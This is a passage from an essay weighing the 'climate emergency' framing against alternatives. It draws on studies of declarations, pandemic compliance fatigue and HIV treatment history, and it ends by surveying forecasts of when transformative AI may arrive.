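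Stacey studied the climate emergency declarations of 16 jurisdictions in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These were all the declarations at national, state, provincial or territorial level, plus those of six major cities. By the time she published in 2022, none of the 16 jurisdictions had used exceptional measures to carry out its plans. They had relied on investment, education, voluntary policies and ordinary legislation.

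This is good evidence against the prediction that climate declarations lead to a formal state of exception, at least in the first few years, but it doesn't rule one out later. Gallarati expects calls for extraordinary powers to grow as the weather gets worse, and thinks it plausible that some government will eventually grant them.

Hulme's prediction about narrow goals was more accurate. All 16 jurisdictions mentioned the need to reduce emissions, and most announced or repeated specific targets. Some also concentrated authority. New Zealand set up a group of ministers under the prime minister, and Toronto's declaration was largely a list of instructions to city staff.

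But several declarations were broader than Hulme feared. New Zealand, Melbourne, Northern Ireland and the UK Parliament included the loss of species in theirs. Vancouver built its response around justice and equality, and Auckland wrote its climate plan with young Māori and added goals for social and cultural well-being. In the United Kingdom and Scotland, assemblies of about 100 citizens discussed what to do. They could only advise, so they had much less power than the assemblies Mittiga wants, but they were also far from rule by experts. Testing Hulme's claim properly would mean looking at budgets as well as plans, because a council can mention poverty in its declaration and still spend all the new money on electric buses.

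In the debate on New Zealand's climate emergency declaration, opposition members criticised it for opposite reasons. Nicola Willis said the declaration had the drama of the word "emergency" but "zero practical effect". Another member warned that ministers would use it to tell people what car to drive and how many flights to take.

Willis may have been closer to the truth, but there is little evidence on the practical effects. Gallarati sees no significant change in the emissions of countries that declared an emergency. He thinks the only notable results were plans that governments would arguably have made anyway, though he does not support this with a statistical comparison. Stacey finds it difficult to say whether the declarations made any difference.

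The evidence from individual governments is mixed. After its First Minister declared a climate emergency, Scotland moved its net zero date from 2050 to 2045, though it had already been working on a new climate law. Canada raised its 2030 target from a 30 per cent cut below 2005 levels to a cut of 40 to 45 per cent, and passed a law requiring net zero by 2050, but the law doesn't refer to the emergency declaration. The Australian Capital Territory planned emissions cuts by 2030 that were 8.5 times as large as it expected without new measures, but this is still a projection. Toronto was planning to reduce its climate funding less than two years after declaring an emergency.

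Neither Gallarati nor Stacey compares councils that declared an emergency with similar councils that did not, before and after the declarations. That would be a better test, though it could still mislead, because councils that already cared about climate change were probably more likely to declare an emergency. Gallarati's and Stacey's work is much stronger evidence that the declarations gave councils no emergency powers than that they achieved nothing.

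Stacey also questions whether a climate declaration has failed if nothing dramatic follows. Specialists in disaster law want governments to spend most of their time on preparation, such as writing plans, deciding who is responsible for what and reducing risks. By that standard, a declaration that leads to targets and regular reports is working as it should. This helpfully corrects the idea that emergencies always call for special powers. But a council making no real effort can also produce plans and reports, and for several years an outsider may not be able to distinguish it from one that is doing its job.

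### Can a council undo its declaration?

Port Macquarie-Hastings, Durham and Calgary have each reversed a climate emergency declaration by an ordinary vote. Hulme wrote that once a government had declared a climate emergency, it was "hard to see how it can be undeclared", which was wrong as a prediction about politics.

Hulme was right that no government would soon be able to announce that it had succeeded and the emergency was over. The councils that rescinded their declarations did so because they had a new majority, wanted to save money or disliked the word, not because they had reached net zero or found that the danger had passed. Durham went on to declare an emergency over social care, which is close to Hulme's idea of letting several emergencies compete for attention, although he would hardly have wanted the climate declaration to be dropped.

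These declarations were easy to undo largely because they had given nobody any power. Durham's councillors had no detentions to end or tariffs to refund, and no official stood to lose authority. A climate emergency declared under the US National Emergencies Act would be different, because a president who had come to rely on its powers could keep renewing it, as presidents have done with the emergency over Iran.

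## Does an emergency that never ends exhaust people?

A climate declaration could wear people out even if it gives nobody any power. They might stop noticing constant warnings, run out of energy for climate work, or lose trust in whoever keeps setting deadlines that pass without a disaster.

Suppose the pipes in a block of flats leak for a year, and every Monday the landlord pins up a notice headed "EMERGENCY". By spring, some tenants walk past the notice without reading it. Others still take the leaks seriously but are tired of carrying buckets, and others stopped believing the landlord when he said the ceiling would fall in by March and it didn't. All three groups do less about the leaks, but each needs a different response. A new notice might get the attention of the first group, while the tired tenants need a pump and those who don't believe the landlord need him to stop naming dates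 he can't be sure of.

The evidence for each problem would also look different. If alarm fades with repetition, the people who have heard the word most should react to it least, even if nobody has asked them to do anything. If effort runs out, people should give up demanding tasks and keep doing easy ones while still agreeing that the danger is real. If missed deadlines reduce trust, it should fall after a date has passed, mainly among people who remember the date.

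### Does the word lose its force?

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested whether "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" affect people differently from "climate change". They wrote fake Associated Press tweets, each with a headline, a picture and the start of a story, and changed only the term. The stories covered threats such as wildfires, responses such as youth protests and state climate plans, or both. According to New Statesman (2021), 2,333 people took part.

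The term "emergency" made no difference to people's fear, hope, support for climate policies, intention to take political action, or belief that people could achieve something together. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) adds that it made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. The subject of the story mattered more. News about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that anyone could do much about it.

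A larger American survey of 5,137 people compared five terms. Canada's National Observer (2024) reports that about 70 per cent were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", against 65 per cent for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48 per cent for "climate justice". Support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat were about the same whichever term the researchers used. In *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024), Bruine de Bruin and Sinatra, who both worked on the survey, advise people to stick with the familiar terms.

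Five percentage points is a small difference compared with the gap between the parties. USC Schaeffer's *Just Say “Climate Change”—Not “Climate Emergency”* reports that, among people who heard the term "climate change", 91 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about it, a gap of 54 points. Changing the term would therefore do little to raise or lower Americans' concern about the climate.

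These results are a problem both for people who chose "emergency" to alarm the public and for critics who say the alarm wears off. If the word never alarmed people much, there was little alarm to wear off. But Feldman suggested another explanation to Grist. One report found that "climate emergency" was 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018, so people may already have stopped noticing it when she ran her experiment in 2020. On that view, the word did alarm people at first, but the effect had faded before the experiment.

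An older study is weak evidence against this. In 2013, when news organisations used "climate crisis" much less, college students who read a passage about the "climate crisis" reported less concern than students whose passage used other names. "Climate disruption" produced the most concern. This suggests that strong wording failed to raise concern even before it became common, though the study tested only students, and the word "crisis" rather than "emergency".

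Experiments of this kind can't show what decades of use would do. Participants read a few tweets or answer some questions once, and those given the milder term have also been hearing about the climate emergency for years. The experiments compare responses to two terms at one time, but the exhaustion claim is about how responses to the same term change over many years. Axios notes that long exposure might build support for action or make some people disengage.

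Researchers on the two American studies give reasons to expect opposite effects from repetition. Feldman thinks people may stop noticing a phrase once it is everywhere. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who led the larger survey, thinks it is harder to feel concern about something "you're not sure you've heard of". If she is right, repetition should make "climate emergency" more effective, at least for a while. Americans have heard "climate change" for decades, and it still produced about as much concern as any term in her survey. But it was never meant as an alarm, so it may not lose its effect the way an alarm does.

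Reactions to these labels change over time. In older surveys, Democrats thought "global warming" sounded more serious and Republicans thought "climate change" did. Bruine de Bruin and Sinatra cite a recent review that found this difference has faded. Results from tests of "emergency" in 2020 or 2024 may go out of date in the same way.

Neither American study followed people over time, so the claim that the word "emergency" loses its effect is still a guess, though a reasonable one, since people stop noticing a constant noise. To test it, researchers would have to question the same people every year or two, in towns that declared an emergency and in similar towns that didn't, and record how often each person hears the word. Even then, concern about the climate could fall because people had started to worry about something newer.

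### Do missed deadlines destroy trust?

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers announced that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains how the estimate became a deadline. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, and researchers converted that limit into a budget of carbon dioxide that the world could still emit. The budget made it easy to ask how long people had left before they reached the limit. The answer was 12 to 34 years from 2018, and headlines used the lower figure.

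Asayama and his co-authors, including Hulme, object that the 12-year deadline makes a gradual danger look like a sudden one. The effects of climate change are more likely to be intermittent and slow, so nothing in particular has to happen in the thirteenth year. When the date arrives and the world looks much as it did before, people may stop believing the warnings, and climate scientists could lose credibility even though most of them never endorsed the deadline. Asayama and his colleagues want the IPCC to challenge it openly.

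The paper also predicts that governments will move a deadline when they can't meet it. One way is to let the temperature go above the limit for a while and count the carbon budget from when it comes back down. The advice to return below 1.5°C before 2100 has a physical basis, because ice sheets melt slowly, but someone who was told in 2018 that everything depended on the next twelve years may see only that the deadline has moved from 2030 to 2100.

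An accurate deadline can look false after it passes. The woman with the tumour would feel as well the day after it became inoperable as the day before. Friends who saw her looking healthy that week might conclude that the surgeons had exaggerated. Scientists who correctly warn about slow dangers can lose credibility in the same way.

Several climate deadlines have already expired. Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, mentions the campaigner Andrew Simms's warning that the world had 100 months before a tipping point, a period that ended in 2016. Prince Charles gave the world 18 months in 2008. Hayes thinks such claims risk disenchanting the public, but neither he nor Asayama and colleagues cite measurements of trust before and after the dates. Feldman and Hart found a small loss of credibility, but it came from reading the word "emergency" once, not from a missed deadline.

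The events of 2018 and 2019 suggest that any damage was limited. Both of those earlier deadlines had expired by then, yet the twelve-year deadline was followed by school strikes around the world, mass civil disobedience and the climate emergency motion in the House of Commons. Asayama and colleagues say the headlines "sparked" these calls for action, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that deadlines are "ineffectual". But most of the school strikers may have been too young to remember the earlier warnings. If so, a movement might survive its missed deadlines by recruiting people who never heard them, though its older members could still lose heart.

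Deadlines also help people to organise. A town that has to replace its gas boilers by 2035 can work out how many trained fitters it needs by 2028, whereas one that has to replace them "soon" can put off the training every year. Hayes accepts that talk of emergencies and deadlines mobilises people and gets policymakers' attention, though he thinks it is a poor guide to policy. Hulme wrote in *Against climate emergency* that it is "never too late to do the right thing". This is true of climate change in general, but a government that relies on it can keep putting off action.

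The risk to trust depends on what kind of deadline people set. The Commons motion, for example, gave ministers six months to bring proposals. If a government misses a deadline for a task like that, voters learn that it has failed to do something, and they have no reason to think less of the scientists. If a date given for the end of the world passes and the world is still here, voters blame the scientists instead. Campaigners could avoid much of this risk by setting dates for tasks and describing the danger as something that gets worse each year.

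The twelve years end in 2030, so researchers still have time to test this properly. They could ask people now whether they remember the deadline and how much they trust climate scientists, then ask the same people again in 2031. If trust fell mainly among those who remembered the deadline, that would support Asayama and colleagues' argument.

### Can people keep up the effort?

Exhaustion through effort is easier to study, because most of the world went through it during the COVID-19 pandemic. From the spring of 2020, governments asked people to do demanding things, such as staying at home and away from friends, and easy things, such as wearing a mask. Nearly 239,000 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, show how compliance with each changed. The figures below are changes on a five-point scale since the first month of restrictions, after allowing for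 how strict the rules were.

| Behaviour | After 5–6 months | After 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People gave up some of the more demanding behaviour and did more of the easier kind, as one would expect if they were tiring. Mobile-phone records from 124 countries showed a similar pattern in distancing. People spent less time at home as the months went by, then slightly more again towards the end of the year. But taken together, the two distancing measures fell by only about 15 per cent from a high starting point.

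Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with tiredness. Deaths fell in many countries over the summer, and it is sensible to take fewer precautions when the danger is lower. Allowing for the trend in deaths made the decline smaller but did not remove it. Lost income doesn't explain the decline well, because distancing fell at least as much in rich countries as in poor ones. Masks were scarce at first, which exaggerates the later rise in mask use. Distancing declined less in countries where people tend to trust strangers, perhaps because it is easier to stay at home if you believe everyone else is too.

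The surveys questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether everyone tired a little or a few people gave up altogether. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) followed 50,851 adults in the United Kingdom from April 2020 to February 2021. About a third said they complied closely throughout. Roughly half relaxed over the summer, then returned to about their earlier level when the second wave came. Only about one in seven became much less compliant and did not fully return to their earlier level, and even they rated their compliance at around 5 out of 7.

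The large group who relaxed their precautions and later resumed them seem to have been responding to the danger, or taking a rest they needed, rather than exhausted. But the participants were volunteers, and people who agree to answer questions about COVID-19 for a year are probably more dutiful than their neighbours. The participants also judged their own compliance. *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* reports no fall in compliance in Israel between two surveys five months apart, but notes that the government had eased its rules in the meantime, so people could take fewer precautions and still feel they were complying.

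In the Netherlands, researchers surveyed 20,475 people in six rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic, but how closely people said they followed them stayed mostly stable, according to *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*. This suggests that people may be able to keep up an effort for more than a year. But the survey began nine months into the pandemic, by which time people who would give up early had probably done so.

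People still felt fatigued. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports that, in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those who felt more weary and demotivated also said they followed the advice less. In a separate experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated this loss of motivation and found that it reduced people's intention to comply. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises surveys in eight countries, which found that fatigue grew with time and with stricter rules, and also when the pandemic became less severe. People seem to find a sacrifice more tiring when they can't see what it is for.

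Easy habits did not last everywhere. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites surveys in five cities in Australia, Britain and the United States in which mask wearing declined too. It also describes a German experiment in which the length of a proposed lockdown reduced public acceptance more than its extent did. Participants were judging a proposal, so they could not yet have tired of it. A government that asks for thirty years of sacrifice may therefore lose support as soon as it announces the plan.

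This evidence is much better than any we have for fading alarm or for the effect of missed deadlines. People do make less of a burdensome effort when they have to repeat it every day, though the decline is slower and less complete than many feared. The studies don't show whether this pattern would hold for decades, because they cover two years at most, and for much of that time people could look forward to a vaccine.

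Responding to climate change also takes a different kind of effort. Staying away from friends is a sacrifice people have to repeat every evening, and so, to a lesser degree, is giving up beef. A household that insulates its loft puts up with a few days of dust and then saves energy for decades with no further effort. Most of the measures that Stacey found governments using after their declarations also require little daily sacrifice from residents. Exhaustion is a more serious danger for people who work on these problems every day, such as campaigners, council climate officers and, in another field, researchers on AI risk.

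### When governments expect people to get tired

In March 2020, some British ministers believed that "behavioural fatigue" would stop people from keeping to a lockdown for long, so it seemed better not to start one too soon. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, writes that the government provided none and that the idea was at least partly responsible for the delay in locking down. He concludes that behavioural fatigue is either a naïve concept or a myth.

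Later studies suggest that Harvey overstated his case a little, since a minority of people did tire. But he was right about the decision, because ministers feared that people would tire quickly, and most were still complying many months later. Lockdown began on 23 March. Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’* reports that the public inquiry estimated that starting a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. This figure comes from a model, and fear of fatigue was only one reason for the delay.

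The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, also thought that with earlier restrictions the lockdown could have been shorter, or might not have been needed at all. If she is right, ministers who waited in order to save people's patience ended up using more of it. Governments could make the same mistake with climate change. If a country starts early, most families can replace their boiler when the old one breaks. If it waits until only a few years are left, they will all have to do it at once, and there won't be enough fitters.

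## Is "chronic condition" a better description of climate change?

If the word "emergency" tires people or makes them expect a quick end, "chronic condition" might be a better name. Climate change will last for generations and people will have to live with much of it, so it sounds like a chronic illness. A woman with diabetes takes her insulin, sees a specialist now and then, and thinks about other things most of the time.

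Several writers have proposed descriptions of this kind, but they want people to do very different things about climate change.

### A condition that people manage

In December 2009 the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen ended in confusion. Two months later 14 people, mostly academics and including Mike Hulme, met to work out what had gone wrong. In *The Hartwell Paper*, Prins, Galiana and colleagues (2010) concluded that governments had mistaken climate change for a problem they could solve. They think it is "better understood as a persistent condition that must be coped with", and that people can only partly manage it.

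They argue that the diplomats who wrote the climate treaties copied agreements on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons, where everyone could tell what success would look like. Climate change is what planners call a "wicked" problem. People can't agree on what the problem is, because how they describe it depends on the remedy they have in mind, and they never know enough to stop studying it. Politicians often respond to such problems by declaring war on them, as they did with cancer, poverty and drugs. This stirs the public at first, but people grow weary when the war isn't won.

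This was a version of the exhaustion argument, made six years before Darebin issued the first climate emergency declaration. The evidence for it was thin. Prins and colleagues cite polls in which people had become less concerned about climate change, but they add that people were more worried about the economy, and this was soon after the 2008 financial crisis.

The Hartwell Paper (2010) recommends reducing emissions indirectly. It compares this approach to the driveways of Capability Brown, the eighteenth-century landscape gardener, which gave visitors a glimpse of the house and then wound through woods and meadows before reaching it. The paper argues that governments should pursue things people want anyway and let emissions fall as a result. These include supplying electricity to the 1.5 billion people who lacked it in 2010 and eliminating soot, which killed about 1.8 million people a year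 through indoor fires and accounted for 5 to 10 per cent of the human influence on warming. Above all, the paper recommends that governments spend the money from a low carbon tax on making clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels.

The steep fall in the price of solar panels supports the advice about cheap energy. *A Better Approach to Climate Policy*, a later defence on the website of Roger Pielke Jr, one of the 14, cites China and India as evidence that clean energy grows fastest where it is economically attractive, not where governments require it. But solar panels became cheap partly because governments subsidised them when they were expensive. Subsidies are a direct approach, as are the mandates that the 2025 report on tipping points rated highly.

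The claim that climate change can't be solved is also too broad. People may never agree on what a just energy system looks like, but the warming itself has a fairly clear stopping point. Temperatures should roughly level off once global net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and governments can measure their emissions without agreeing on what climate change means.

### An epic, or worse than an emergency

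Maloy thinks an emergency is a danger near its beginning. He also has doubts about "chronic crisis", because nobody could tell when the decisive moment of such a crisis had come. He prefers "political epic", meaning a long collective effort that progresses gradually, has obscure origins and leads to anticlimactic outcomes.

His main example is the Cold War. It lasted nearly half a century and included several acute dangers, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but people living through it couldn't tell how far along they were, and hardly anyone foresaw its end. An epic can therefore include emergencies without itself being an emergency.

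Maloy thinks people in an epic need endurance more than brilliance. He admires Jane Pittman, the heroine of an Ernest Gaines novel, who grows up in slavery and lives to 110, long enough to see the civil rights protests. He wants people to seek "salvage more than salvation" by asking which of their values are worth preserving, and to be wary of experts who offer rescue through technology such as solar geoengineering.

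He also makes a good point about emergency powers. Democracies developed during long periods of calm with occasional shocks, so they could suspend normal procedures briefly and then return to them. If storms, epidemics and price shocks become frequent enough, calm periods will be rare. A government that suspended consultation for a month after each disaster might hardly ever restore it, even though every suspension was temporary.

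Advice to endure is good for damage that nobody can now prevent, but it is much less useful to a minister deciding when to close a coal plant. The Cold War is also a misleading comparison, because each side could reasonably hope to outlast the other, while nobody can outlast the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

The philosopher Rupert Read, a supporter of Extinction Rebellion, thinks the word "emergency" is too optimistic. He argues in *This is not an 'emergency'*, an essay on his website, that emergencies are short, intense events that people can fix, and that nobody can fix climate change because the stable climate in which farming and cities developed has gone. He thinks declaring an emergency might have made sense forty years ago, but that anyone who stays in "emergency mode" now either doesn't mean it or will burn out.

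The essay describes a city that declared a climate emergency and later a housing emergency. One councillor objected that the second declaration weakened the first. The council now spends most of its time on housing, because people need homes today and still think of climate change as a problem for the future. This is an anecdote about an unnamed city, but it resembles what happened in Durham, and it suggests that competing emergencies don't necessarily balance each other, as Hulme thought they might.

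Read's essay recommends "transformative adaptation", in which people accept that the old normal is over, prepare for the damage, and change how they live to avoid adding to it. A family asleep in a burning house has an emergency before the smoke wakes them, so the essay is wrong to say that talk of an emergency is senseless if people don't feel any urgency. People may also be able to keep a situation from getting much worse even if they can't restore it to normal. For example, it may not be too late to save the Greenland ice sheet, even if it is too late to save most coral reefs.

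The Swedish scholar Andreas Malm combines the two terms in his 2020 book *Corona, Climate, Chronic Emergency*. He argues that governments acted quickly against COVID-19 but treated only the symptoms, not causes such as deforestation. In his view, the emergency is chronic because new diseases, fires and floods will keep coming until someone tackles their causes. He wants states to use their power to do this, including by taking over fossil fuel companies.

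"Chronic emergency" is an awkward phrase, but it recognises that a danger can be both lasting and urgent. One can accept Malm's description without accepting his programme, which would give the state great power to deal with a danger he expects to last. The history of the Iranian sanctions and the British detentions is a reason to ask when the state would give that power back.

### Why holding steady is not enough

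A person who manages her diabetes well can do the same things each year and expect to stay about as healthy. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, like water in a flat below a steadily leaking pipe, so climate change would keep getting worse even if emissions held steady.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, which makes 420 billion tonnes in ten years:

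420 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.19°C

The panel's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so ten years of level emissions would add between 0.11 and 0.26°C. Several tipping points probably lie within a few tenths of a degree of today's temperature, so this is a lot of warming, even if nothing appears to get worse during the decade.

The table uses the best estimate to compare four ways the next forty years could go. It counts only carbon dioxide and assumes that when emissions fall, they fall by the same amount each year.

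| What emissions do | Total emitted (billion tonnes) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to zero over 30 years, starting now | 630 | 0.28°C |
| Stay level for 10 years, then fall to zero over 30 | 1,050 | 0.47°C |
| Stay level for 10 years, then fall to zero over 10 | 630 | 0.28°C |
| Stay level for 40 years | 1,680 | 0.76°C |

If the world waits ten years, it can still limit the extra warming to 0.28°C, but it will then have to do thirty years' work in ten.

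Climate change is therefore more like a progressive disease, such as glaucoma, than a stable one. Glaucoma gradually damages the optic nerve, often before the patient notices, and no treatment can restore lost sight. Eye drops can slow or stop the damage, so she has most to gain by starting early. She doesn't need an ambulance, and she will probably take the drops for life. But a clinic that made her wait three years for an appointment because her condition was "chronic" would be making a serious mistake.

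A defender of "chronic condition" can reply that neglected diabetes also destroys people's eyes and kidneys. This is true, and it helps show when the name is accurate. Diabetes is stable only while treatment is adequate, so a doctor who calls a patient's diabetes stable is reporting that the treatment works.

Climate change could also become stable in this sense. After net zero, the seas would keep rising for centuries, and people would have to maintain flood defences and keep hospitals cool in summer, but the temperature would no longer climb every year. "Chronic condition" would then be a good description. The term already suits adapting to damage that nobody can prevent, which Prins and colleagues wanted governments to separate from cutting emissions, but it doesn't yet suit the emissions themselves.

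### How HIV became a chronic condition

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, shows what it takes for a deadly disease to become a chronic one. People who catch it typically have no symptoms for eight to ten years, though they can infect others during that time. Without treatment, it eventually kills almost all of them. In the 1990s doctors began combining antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus for as long as the patient takes them but don't cure the infection.

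Hannie Dlamini, a campaigner in Eswatini (then Swaziland), learned at 18 that he had HIV. In 1995 he became one of the first people there to say so publicly, and in 2002 he and others asked the government for antiretroviral drugs. According to UNAIDS's *How communities led in the HIV response*, he has now lived with the virus for 32 years.

People with HIV who receive treatment can now expect a near-normal lifespan, according to GZERO Media's *The world has the tools to end AIDS*. In 2025, 41 million people had HIV and 32 million of them were receiving treatment. In the other nine million or so, the disease progresses as it did in 1985. AIDS-related deaths fell by 57 per cent from 2010 to 2025, but the disease still killed 570,000 people in 2025.

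AIDS became a chronic condition because of the drugs, and a new name alone would not have made it one. If health ministers had started calling it chronic in 1990, they would have been wrong, and they might have been slower to look for a treatment.

### Swaziland's long emergency

Foreign donors did not treat Swaziland's HIV epidemic as an emergency, even though 42.6 per cent of pregnant women tested at the country's antenatal clinics had HIV by 2004, up from 3.9 per cent in 1992. Life expectancy had fallen from 60 years to 31 in seven years, and nearly a third of children were orphans or otherwise vulnerable.

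*Reviewing ‘Emergencies’ for Swaziland* (Whiteside and Whalley, 2007) blamed this partly on how aid agencies think. Agencies expected a disaster to strike suddenly, interrupt a country's progress and then pass. AIDS had arrived slowly and killed the nurses and teachers who might have dealt with it. By the time the death rate became shocking, people had come to accept the situation as "normal". The report called the epidemic a "chronic emergency", thirteen years before Malm's book, and named climate change as another danger that the usual definitions would miss.

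One common test for an emergency is a death rate of more than one person in 10,000 per day. Whiteside and Whalley say that Swaziland had passed this threshold. This seems inconsistent with their own national figure for 2004 of 21.2 deaths per 1,000 people in a year, or about 0.6 per 10,000 per day, though they also refer to a more recent analysis of the country's regions. Their argument doesn't depend on whether Swaziland passed the threshold, because they think the test works poorly for slow disasters. Agencies that rely on it learn when a situation has become critical, which may be long after they should have stepped in.

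They propose tracking measures including life expectancy, harvests, poverty and the death rate, and treating a sustained worsening as the main sign of an emergency. This approach would have drawn attention to Swaziland years earlier. It would also need some limit, since a long recession can worsen several of these measures in a country that is in no great danger.

The report called for both a fast response and a lasting one. In 2007 only 28 per cent of the people who needed antiretroviral drugs were getting them, and more people died with each month of delay. But patients would need the drugs for life, so the emergency money had to pay for training staff and building up clinics as well as for medicine. Whiteside and Scott Naysmith later wrote in the *Mail & Guardian* that such epidemics would threaten southern Africa "for many generations".

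Calling the epidemic an emergency had some effect. Whiteside and Henry report in *The impact of HIV and AIDS research* that the World Bank sent a fact-finding mission to Swaziland after hearing the findings, then drew up an interim strategy for the country. But the Bank still classified Swaziland as "middle-income", so it could not get the grants and cheap loans available to poorer countries. This evidence comes from the research centre that helped produce the report, and only 20 of the 50 people who received its questionnaire replied. Treatment later reached 78 per cent of those who needed it, according to a newspaper report summarised by KFF, a health policy organisation, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the word "emergency".

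### What happened to the emergency plan

Much of the money for AIDS treatment in Africa came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush launched in 2003. GZERO Media credits it with saving 26 million lives. PEPFAR began as a response to a catastrophe, but its patients needed drugs every day for life, so twenty years later it was largely providing long-term care.

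In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered programmes to stop work. It allowed some HIV services to continue, but according to the Bush Center, a maternity clinic in Côte d'Ivoire that had permission to treat its patients still couldn't get the drugs. In February the government cancelled nearly 10,000 aid awards, ending about 90 per cent of the funding from USAID, which had handled nearly 60 per cent of PEPFAR's direct assistance to countries. America's contribution to fighting HIV fell from $8 billion to $6 billion that year.

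At a conference in July 2026, American officials described a replacement for the old system. Smart reports in *State Department lays out a new global health arrangement in Rio* that countries will sign five-year agreements under which they gradually take over running and paying for routine services. The same month, *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026) reported that 120 American funding awards for HIV work were due to expire in September, with no concrete replacement.

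The United States will pay its usual $45 million for Namibia's HIV program in the 2027 fiscal year and then offer only technical help. On paper, this is the right policy for a chronic condition, because a country can't run its clinics on another country's emergency money for ever. Namibia looks ready to take over. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. phases out $45-million annual support for Namibia HIV program* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of Namibians with HIV know they have it, 98 per cent of those are on treatment, and treatment has suppressed the virus in 98 per cent of those. Together, these figures mean that about 92 per cent of Namibians with HIV have the virus suppressed.

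Doctors move patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward when the patients are well enough, but other countries are losing American health funding for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. The United States ended its health funding to Zimbabwe in September 2026 after Zimbabwe's government refused to share sensitive health data, although American money had made up more than 40 per cent of the country's HIV spending. It is withdrawing funding from South Africa partly because of a dispute over land ownership.

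Officials could have frozen PEPFAR just as quickly if Bush had called it a chronic care plan instead of an emergency plan. Despite its name, the programme operates largely under permanent American law and can continue for as long as Congress funds it, according to KFF's *An Update on PEPFAR Reauthorization*. Its latest reauthorisation lapsed in March 2025, two months after the freeze.

### When preventable harm looks normal

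The cultural theorist Eric Cazdyn gives a reason to distrust the word "chronic". In *The Already Dead* (2012), he describes a "new chronic", in which medicine manages diseases indefinitely and no longer aims to cure them. He thinks the same has happened in politics, where people learn to manage intolerable conditions instead of trying to end them. A government that treated climate change this way could build sea walls, hand out fans in heatwaves and believe it was coping, even though emissions had not fallen.

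People in Swaziland had begun to see the loss of so many parents to AIDS as ordinary, so the danger is real. This happened without anyone telling them that AIDS was a chronic condition, so the term isn't necessary for the effect. But it would have given an official who wanted to do nothing a respectable way to justify that.

Those who prefer steady institutions to alarm have a strong reply in the treatment of HIV. Alarm may have persuaded Congress to pay for PEPFAR, but nurses, laboratories and regular deliveries then kept people alive for twenty years, mostly without making the news. Managing HIV also did not stop researchers from looking for something better. Lenacapavir, a newer drug, can prevent infection with two injections a year, and a generic version will be available to 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027 for $40 per patient a year.

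Cazdyn's worry fits better with what happened to HIV prevention when money ran short. Between 2024 and 2025, HIV testing in eastern and southern Africa fell by 13 per cent and condom distribution by 17 per cent. In Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, the number of people taking preventive drugs fell by more than half. Patients complain when a clinic runs out of pills, but people who would have avoided infection never find out that prevention would have protected them. The same could happen with climate change. People in a flooded town will demand a sea wall, and the council will have good reasons to build one, but nobody can identify a flood that was prevented by closing a power station.

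## Is AI risk an emergency if transformative AI arrives slowly?

Slow arrival is only an assumption, because forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. Some expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others don't expect a system that can outperform good professionals across office work until about 2050.

The later date comes from a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defines AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional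 in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. If AGI comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and superforecasters expect it in 2047. These dates leave out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't come this century, so the panel is more cautious than the dates alone suggest.

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

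These forecasters have changed their minds several times this year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead still gave a 20 per cent chance that such AI would not arrive before 2035, even if progress went as fast as technically possible.

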